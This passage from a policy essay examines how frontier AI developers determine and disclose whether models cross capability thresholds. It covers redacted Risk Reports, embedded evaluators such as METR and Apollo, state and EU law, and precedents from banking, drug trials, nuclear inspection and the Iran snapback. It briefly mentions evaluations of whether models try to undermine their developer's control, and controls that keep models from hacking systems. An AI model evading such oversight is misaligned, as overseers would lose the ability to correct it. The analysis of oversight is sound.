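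The next year the government adjusted the lake level it used. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Announces Actions to Protect Colorado River System* (2022) projects Lake Mead at 1,040.78 feet but uses 1,047.61 feet for the determination. Reclamation had held back 480,000 acre-feet upstream in Lake Powell, and the department counted that water as if it had reached Lake Mead.

This was defensible, since Lake Mead lacked the water only because the government had kept it upstream. But it also spared the states a larger cut while the lake was falling, and outsiders could calculate the difference. Under the Colorado River Authority of Utah's *Attachment B Exhibit 1 LB Drought Operations* (2021), California owes 200,000 acre-feet when the lake is between 1,040 and 1,045 feet. At the adjusted level it owed nothing. A schedule presented by Anne Castle, a former assistant interior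 secretary, shows that without the adjustment Arizona would have owed another 48,000 acre-feet and Nevada another 2,000. An AI developer could make a similar adjustment to a test score without anyone outside the company knowing.

These rules expire at the end of 2026, and the states could not agree on a replacement. The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) therefore impose a temporary plan for 2027 and 2028. Arizona, California and Nevada will together lose 1.25 million acre-feet a year, a sixth of their normal supply, regardless of Lake Mead's level. If the forecast shows the lake falling below 1,010 feet within 12 months, the Secretary must consult the states and tribes, but this does not trigger a predetermined cut. The forecast still determines how much water Reclamation releases from Lake Powell.

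So the public will still have the indicator for Lake Mead, but no longer a table that converts it into a cut. Publishing the indicator did not keep the reservoirs from falling or the states from disagreeing over who should use less. In August 2026 both reservoirs hit record lows, and the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) reports that Nevada has gone to court and Arizona has joined it.

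### From an internal test to a public statement

Anthropic's policy sets out how the company decides and what it discloses.

| Step | What the company has | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The test questions and full results | Nothing, unless an outside evaluator takes part |
| Determination | A draft Risk Report and criticism from staff, which go to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Nothing yet |
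| Release of a model | All the evidence | A system card, with selected results and the company's conclusion |
| Risk Report, every three to six months | The full report, which at least 200 employees receive | A redacted version |
| Internal use of a model | Test results and daily experience with the model | An analysis, if the company decides that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public |

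The analysis of an internal model is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that the model poses significantly more risk, not within 30 days of staff beginning to use it. If the company took two months to decide, outsiders could wait three months after staff started using the model. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow by about 70% in that time. Anthropic has less discretion over models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research, because the next Risk Report must automatically include them.

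The policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redacting a Risk Report, and allows for others. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction and aims to justify each one briefly. Employees with ordinary clearance get a version with few redactions, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

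Outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and is redacted so heavily that readers can't judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The reviewer then sees everything except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold, and says publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold doesn't require review, although that is when readers would most want one. In that case, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, or Anthropic can arrange one voluntarily. METR reviewed part of the August 2026 report.

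Other large developers also publish their determinations. OpenAI did so for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, and Google DeepMind did so for the two models that set off its early-warning alerts. But when Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, Williams and Freund found that no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed, or covered internal models, in a structured way.

These verdicts are hard to check against the promises behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and other industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. But when a document is vague, outsiders often cannot tell whether the company has kept its commitments.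 Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Without a log of changes, an outsider can't easily tell such a change from a sensible revision.

### What the law makes public

Three sets of rules now require some disclosure. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | What the public gets | What an authority gets |
|---|---|---|
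| California's SB 53 | The safety framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same framework and report | The same kinds of summaries and incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework, and a report on each model |

In both American states, a large developer's public report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a developer that redacts its documents must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. A system card can serve as the report, according to another law firm, Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

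The results should usually reveal what the company concluded about a model it has released, but they reveal much less about internal models. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, developers send summaries of their risk assessments of internal models confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier draft would have made the assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. State officials may therefore be the only people outside a company who know it is worried about an internal model.

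Incident reports are also mostly confidential. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or sooner if it threatens lives. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from public-records requests, although the state may share them with legislators and the federal government. Developers must state in each report whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

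SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban gives a published verdict some legal weight but does not address verdicts that a company never publishes.

### Which secrets cover the verdict

Developers have good reasons to keep secret how they reached a determination, but most of those reasons don't apply to the determination itself.

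| Reason for secrecy | What it justifies withholding | Does it cover the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail | Which steps in making a weapon the model helped with | No |
| Test contamination | Questions and answers that could end up in a later model's training data | No |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and plans | Partly, for an unreleased model |
| Security | How the filters and the protection of the weights work | Perhaps, until the safeguards are ready |

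*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. The companies could give their reason without publishing anything useful to a weapon-maker.

The security argument is stronger for a model that is still internal. Announcing that it can break into well-defended networks tells thieves that it is worth stealing. Capable thieves probably assume this about any leading developer's newest model, but it still seems reasonable to delay the announcement for a few weeks while the company finishes its safeguards.

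Commercial secrecy is harder to assess because disclosure would also inform rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of the AI race, hidden progress undermines cooperation, so disclosing it could help. But in Armstrong's older model, knowing about each other's progress might lead rivals to take more risks. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, so it can't regard every such determination as too sensitive to disclose.

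Published indicators can make an American bank look healthier than its supervisors think it is. Banks publish their capital ratios, which anyone can use to work out roughly where a bank stands under prompt corrective action. Examiners also rate each bank from 1 to 5, taking into account its management and its access to cash, but they keep the rating confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run. The public could see that Silicon Valley Bank was "well capitalised" but not that supervisors had dozens of unresolved concerns about it. An AI developer can't justify confidentiality in the same way, because a model does not become more capable when people learn that it is dangerous.

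Bank stress tests are a better precedent. The Federal Reserve estimates how much capital each large bank would have left after a hypothetical recession and publishes the result for each bank by name. For years it withheld the full details of its models, partly to stop banks from arranging their assets to suit the test. AI developers have a similar reason to keep test questions private. Banks objected that they could not check the results, and in 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models. Withholding the method is therefore a drawback even when an independent body runs the test, and a more serious one when a company tests itself.

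### The least a developer could publish

A developer could publish a short record each time it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, including when it decides the model has not. The record would have six parts, and there are already public examples of each.

| Part of the record | Public example |
|---|---|
| The threshold, in its exact wording | Anthropic's policy, with its log of changes |
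| The date of the decision | Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026 |
| The verdict | OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High |
| Confidence | Anthropic held its view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" |
| Dissent | METR said that most, but not all, of its researchers leaned towards thinking Anthropic's July models were below the threshold |
| The response | ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 |

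The record should also give the date when staff began using the model, so that outsiders can see how long the decision took.

Confidence would be more useful if companies reported it as a number. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its first model has crossed a threshold, 20% for the second and 30% for the third. It could truthfully report "probably not crossed" three times. But the chance that at least one model has crossed the threshold is no lower than 30%, and about 50% if the three judgements are independent. The numbers would be rough guesses, but they would show that the company's doubts were growing.

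The most serious objection is that outsiders could not check such a record. Water users could challenge the 2022 adjustment because they had both the lake levels and the schedule of cuts. Readers of an AI developer's record could notice only that the wording of a threshold had changed, that two determinations were hard to reconcile, or that a promised safeguard was never put in place. Being able to notice these problems is useful, but it does not replace evaluators who can see the evidence and have the right to publish their conclusions.

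Publication could also discourage honest findings. Anthropic made a similar argument against its old policy, under which declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force a pause. A duty to publish burdens a company much less than a pause, and if every tested model needs an entry, the company can't avoid publicity by saying nothing. It could still test half-heartedly and report that it found no danger. Requiring the company to rule the danger out would make half-hearted testing less attractive.

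A government such as California's could publish only the number of internal models that might have crossed a threshold. American regulators do this with troubled banks, announcing how many are on the problem list without naming them. That list had 702 banks at the end of 2009, so it was hard to guess which ones were on it. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so people would quickly guess which company was involved, and a short delay in publication would probably protect it better than anonymity.

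Publishing dissent might make people less willing to disagree. If six people take part in a decision and one objects, colleagues will know who it was even if the record gives no name. A company could reduce this risk by collecting views anonymously from everyone who reads the full report. At Anthropic that would be at least 200 people, and the company already has an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches of the policy.

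## Who could independently decide that a threshold has been crossed

Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed would cost a developer $50 million in safeguards and delay. If the developer wrongly declares the model safe, it has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost it $500 million in fines and lost business. The wrong finding costs $25 million on average, so the developer gains by making it. Declaring the threshold crossed is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above 10%, and for AI that chance is probably low, because usually no later figure proves such a finding wrong.

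A company can get the answer it prefers without lying, by choosing among reasonable analyses. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on choices in the analysis. An analyst who wanted a result below the 2x threshold would have had several defensible ways to get one.

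Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, when it made a declaration less burdensome. The change may have worked, because in November the company told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. But companies also have legal reasons to be frank with investors. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework".

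The other remedy is to have somebody else make the finding. Boeing's employees made findings on a regulator's behalf while Boeing paid them, so it matters a great deal who that somebody is. An independent decider should pass five tests:

- access: it can see what the developer's own staff see, including models still in training
- competence: it can tell when a test result is misleading
- funding: it loses nothing by giving an unwelcome answer
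- freedom to publish: it can tell the public what it found, and what it was unable to check
- authority: its finding takes effect even if the developer disagrees

### Monitoring boards and resident inspectors

Drug companies face a similar temptation when a trial of a promising drug starts to go badly. In many large trials, neither the patients nor the company knows who is getting the drug. Only a data monitoring board, a small panel of outside doctors and statisticians, sees the results for each treatment group as they come in. The board compares them with limits the trial's designers wrote down in advance.

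In December 2006, the board for a Pfizer trial of the heart drug torcetrapib found that 82 patients taking it had died, against 51 in a comparison group of about the same size. If the drug made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The board recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer immediately abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

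The board had better access to the data than the company did, and its members knew how to interpret it. Companies usually pay board members, but the fee doesn't depend on what the members recommend. Boards publish little while a trial is running, and formally they usually only give advice. Companies nearly always take it, partly because they will later need a regulator's approval to sell the drug. An AI developer that ignored its evaluator would often face no such regulator.

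AI developers could copy the practice of writing limits in advance without waiting for a regulator. Before the next model exists, Anthropic and METR could agree on which measure of progress to use, which years to use as the baseline, and how to treat other developers' models. That would considerably narrow the range between 1.1 and 2.9.

Nuclear inspectors have more power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors, usually at least two, at every operating American nuclear plant. They can go almost anywhere on the site without an escort and read the plant's records of faults. The NRC moves them to another plant after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Plants pay fees that cover most of the agency's budget, but they can't choose their inspectors or stop paying a strict one. The inspectors report what they find, and the NRC can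 order a plant to shut down.

Even a regulator that passes all five tests may hesitate to use its authority. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by 31 December. The agency then let the plant run until mid-February, and workers found the hole in the reactor's lid soon after the shutdown. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

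### METR inside Anthropic

The closest thing to a resident inspector in AI is a METR team at Anthropic. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving the team employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

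There is a good argument for putting evaluators inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the one behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. (Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion.)

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of a review matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR later did a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose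 that redactions had been made. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic redacted more under the better terms, but the deeper study also contained far more confidential information. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing power, headcount and use of AI. An evaluator with more access can publish less of its evidence, so readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, since METR took no payment for the study, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models.

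The study also disclosed uncertainty that Anthropic had not made public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public would probably not have learned of this uncertainty without an outside reader of the private version.

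Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of a Risk Report may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company, but they may be friends.

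METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company, though one disagreement can't settle the question. The complaint about staffing has some force, because the study used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but an AI company can send its evaluators home, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

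### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access as well. On 16 November, the company named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also draws on announcements by two of them, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

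| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, which studies AI behaviour | How good OpenAI's internal alignment tests are | Six weeks on site, with findings for OpenAI and the public |
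| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some of what it learns |

The four groups cover useful subjects, but none of them has the job of deciding whether a model is High or Critical under OpenAI's framework.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the programme much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the access falls short. Assessors get only the models, code, data and conversations that OpenAI thinks each assessment needs, so they are less likely than employees to come across a problem that nobody was looking for. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that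 OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a weak claim to independence.

Apollo's terms for publishing are more detailed. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

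That rule keeps rumours out of the reports. It also gives OpenAI some control over the most valuable information an embedded assessor can get, which is what staff know but have not written down. The right to report a refusal partly offsets this control, because a long list of refusals would look bad.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

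OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It gave no further details of what they had done.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also says that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals may have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly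 about safety, and it urges the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator the company invited. Outsiders can't tell without knowing which rule OpenAI had in mind and what the researchers shared. Whichever account is right, anyone at OpenAI who talks to METR or Apollo now has a reason to say less, at least until the company makes clear what staff may share.

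Federal law gives American nuclear workers better protection. A plant may not punish them for taking a safety concern to the NRC, and a worker fired for doing so can seek reinstatement. An AI developer could offer something similar in its agreement with an evaluator. The agreement could state what employees may discuss and let someone outside the company's management hear any dispute before the company dismisses anyone.

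### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they have since agreed to.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
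|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors may start work with no standard to check against. Because the standards are internal, an auditor could confirm that a company has met a low bar.

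Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could meet the commitment by hiring the firm that helped design its controls, giving it a narrow task and publishing a favourable report. Another could meet it by giving a demanding outsider full access. The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

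There is good evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. Each of these factories got an auditor at random, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

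The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one helped. The repeated measurements would also be hard to copy for AI, because two evaluators can study the same model and reasonably disagree about whether it is dangerous, while a second inspector can recheck a chimney with the same instrument. The accord also lacks a central fund and random assignment, though neither requires better science.

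### Scoring the candidates

The scores below are rough judgements. They reflect current practice for bodies that already exist. Neither licensed auditors nor a regulator yet decides whether models have crossed developers' capability thresholds, so their scores assume a well-designed law that gives them that role.

| Candidate | Access | Competence | Funding | Freedom to publish | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
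| Government institutes | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Good at Anthropic, fair elsewhere | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Commercial auditors | Fair | Good on procedures, poor on models | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Licensed auditors | Good | Fair | Good if a central fund pays | Good | Fair |
| International panel | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Regulator | Good | Poor at first | Good | Fair | Good |

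The government institutes are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund them, so no developer can cut off their money, but they test models largely by agreement with developers. They also answer to governments that want their own AI industries to succeed.

Nonprofit evaluators have the most relevant experience. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four rival developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their most capable internal models in the same month. Nonprofits score only "fair" on funding because a group that loses access to a developer's models also loses much of its purpose, even if the developer never paid it.

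An international panel could earn trust, as the Famine Review Committee has. Like that committee, it would probably also lack data, because AI developers would be reluctant to share their secrets with a panel drawn from many countries.

A regulator is the only candidate with full authority, but it is also the most likely to lack skilled staff, because it would compete with AI companies for them. It could partly solve this by leaving the testing to an institute or nonprofit and making only the final decision itself. Licensed auditors would have the next most authority, because a law could make a release depend on their approval, but they would need somebody to supervise them.

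### Reviewing a decision or making it

None of the arrangements under way gives the decision to an outsider. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make "the ultimate determination", and the outside reviewer comments on whether the company's reasoning is sound. An outside review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if Anthropic has itself concluded that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and has heavily redacted the report. Whether Anthropic's finding must be checked therefore depends largely on the finding itself. OpenAI's assessors examine parts of its safety work, and auditors under the accord examine controls. Like Europe's fiscal councils, all of them can criticise a decision but not overrule it.

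Review can still change what a company writes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May 2026, it expected Anthropic to update the public version of its argument, and planned to publish a further review if the changes affected METR's opinion. Review may sometimes change decisions too. Cotra notes that in early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. METR published its study on 5 November, and by 10 November Anthropic was telling investors that it had met the threshold. The study may have hastened this, but Anthropic could have been about to say so anyway.

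The difference between reviewing and deciding matters most when the evidence is unclear. METR doubted whether Anthropic's July models were still below the threshold, but it was only a reviewer, so Anthropic's finding stood. If METR had been the one deciding, under a rule that a threshold counts as crossed unless the evidence rules that out, its doubt would have been enough to count the models as past the threshold.

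Anthropic's policy says that, for the industry as a whole, it would probably be best for third parties to determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The company could start now by promising to treat METR's finding on one threshold as final. Automated research would be a sensible choice, because METR has already studied the evidence and the response to crossing that threshold doesn't include a pause, so Anthropic would risk little by giving up control of the decision. Anthropic could still withdraw the promise, but it would have to do so publicly, and probably when METR was about to reach a finding that the company disliked.

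## Law, enforcement and defaults that take effect without a new decision

Even if METR had the final say on whether a model had crossed a threshold, somebody would still have to act on its finding. A binding default makes the response happen unless someone with authority stops it, so delay and disagreement no longer tend to result in inaction. A well-known example is the "snapback" clause of the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions.

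### How the Iran snapback worked

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran broke the nuclear deal. Resolution 2231 (2015) avoided this by making the return of sanctions the default. Any country in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another had significantly failed to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.

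The clause let the country that gave notice cancel the process within the 30 days by reporting that the problem was resolved. If sanctions returned, they would not apply retroactively to contracts that already complied with the deal. If no one had used the clause by 18 October 2025, it would lapse and the sanctions would end permanently.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) waited until 2025 to use the clause. In July, they offered Iran a one-time extension if it resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium (German Federal Foreign Office, *E3 joint statement on Iran*, 2025). In August, they warned that Iran's enriched uranium was more than 40 times the limit (E3, 2025). They gave notice on 28 August, 51 days before the clause expired.

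On 19 September the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted. Mishra (2025) reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained. The proposal was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

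The default worked as its designers intended, but only after someone chose to start it. International inspectors had issued more than 60 reports of Iranian breaches over six years, and none started the 30-day clock. The expiry date probably did more than the reports to force a decision, because waiting past it would have ended the sanctions permanently.

### A default that two powers refused to accept

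Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." According to *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026), Russia, China and Iran argue that the three European countries skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which could take up to 50 days. With the 30 days at the Council, the process could take up to 80 days, so a country starting from scratch would have had to begin by 30 July to be sure of finishing before the clause expired.

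The Europeans reply that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification, and its wording supports them. They also say they started the dispute procedure in 2020, although the later steps never took place. But they had earlier made the same argument as Russia, telling Iran that it could not reduce its commitments without first completing the procedure. A default needs clear wording about what triggers it, because anyone who dislikes the result will look for a missed step.

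The committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from listing a new company, investigating a breach or even agreeing on an agenda. Their dispute with the other members over the sanctions also delayed the appointment of chairs for all the Council's committees. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the delay had lasted a record eight months. In September the Iran committee still had no chair or panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

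The snapback was still useful because countries that accept it can enforce the sanctions themselves. But a default can only settle what happens when people fail to agree, and can't make the losing side carry out the result. It may also leave enforcers with less information. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes how Iran moved to suspend a new inspection agreement after the sanctions returned. A harsh default could likewise give an AI developer a reason to end its outside evaluators' access.

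### What the law can compel

AI had an outside enforcer by December 2026, so the common objection that it has none, and therefore has little to learn from older regimes, was out of date. The table shows who can punish a developer and whether crossing a capability threshold stops a release.

| Rules | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Does a crossed threshold stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, since August 2026 | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not automatically, but the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
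| EU Code of Practice | The Commission, through the Act | None of its own | Only if the company judges the risk unacceptable by its own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Only if the company's own framework requires it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state's attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Only if the company's own framework requires it |
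| White House accord | Nobody | None | No |

The EU has the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it can require safeguards or take the model off the European market, and fine a company that refuses. The model stays on sale unless the Commission decides to act. These powers also cover only models offered in the EU, not one that a company uses solely for its own research in California.

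The Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the Act. A signatory promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Of these rules, this one comes closest to making a threshold stop a release. However, the company both writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them, so a company that wants to release a model can favor release at either step.

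California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which gives a voluntary threshold some legal force. If a company's framework rules out a release and the company releases the model anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's legislature first passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Both laws mainly require disclosure. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's plan for federal legislation, argues that transparency is no longer sufficient.

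The state penalties are also small. SB 53's rules for large developers cover companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, and a company of that size takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. If obeying a threshold would cost $50 million in safeguards and delay, a $1 million fine would not make obeying it cheaper, even if the fine were certain. The EU's maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue. A company with yearly revenue of €10 billion could owe €300 million, so a €50 million safeguard would be cheaper than ignoring the rule if the company saw more than a 17% chance of the full fine.

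An early dispute over SB 53 shows how much depends on the company's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A court would have to interpret that wording, which OpenAI wrote and could change.

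Ordinary liability law adds some pressure, because people harmed by a model can sue. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any new federal law to preserve this liability, so that complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits. But courts award damages after the harm, so lawsuits are little use against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

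### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 takes up two pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
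- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord contains no capability threshold, so a company can implement all four layers without having to hold back a model. It creates no legal requirements or penalties, although it says legislation may eventually make sense. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

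It could still matter indirectly, because a company that publicly claims to have set up these controls when it hasn't may be liable for deceiving customers or investors. But that liability applies only to false statements, so a company that truthfully reported weak controls would face little risk.

### Restrictions without a published threshold

Two months before the accord, the US government had shown that it could stop a release when it wanted to. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials decided its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the government as restricting and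 selectively releasing models with few rules or little transparency.

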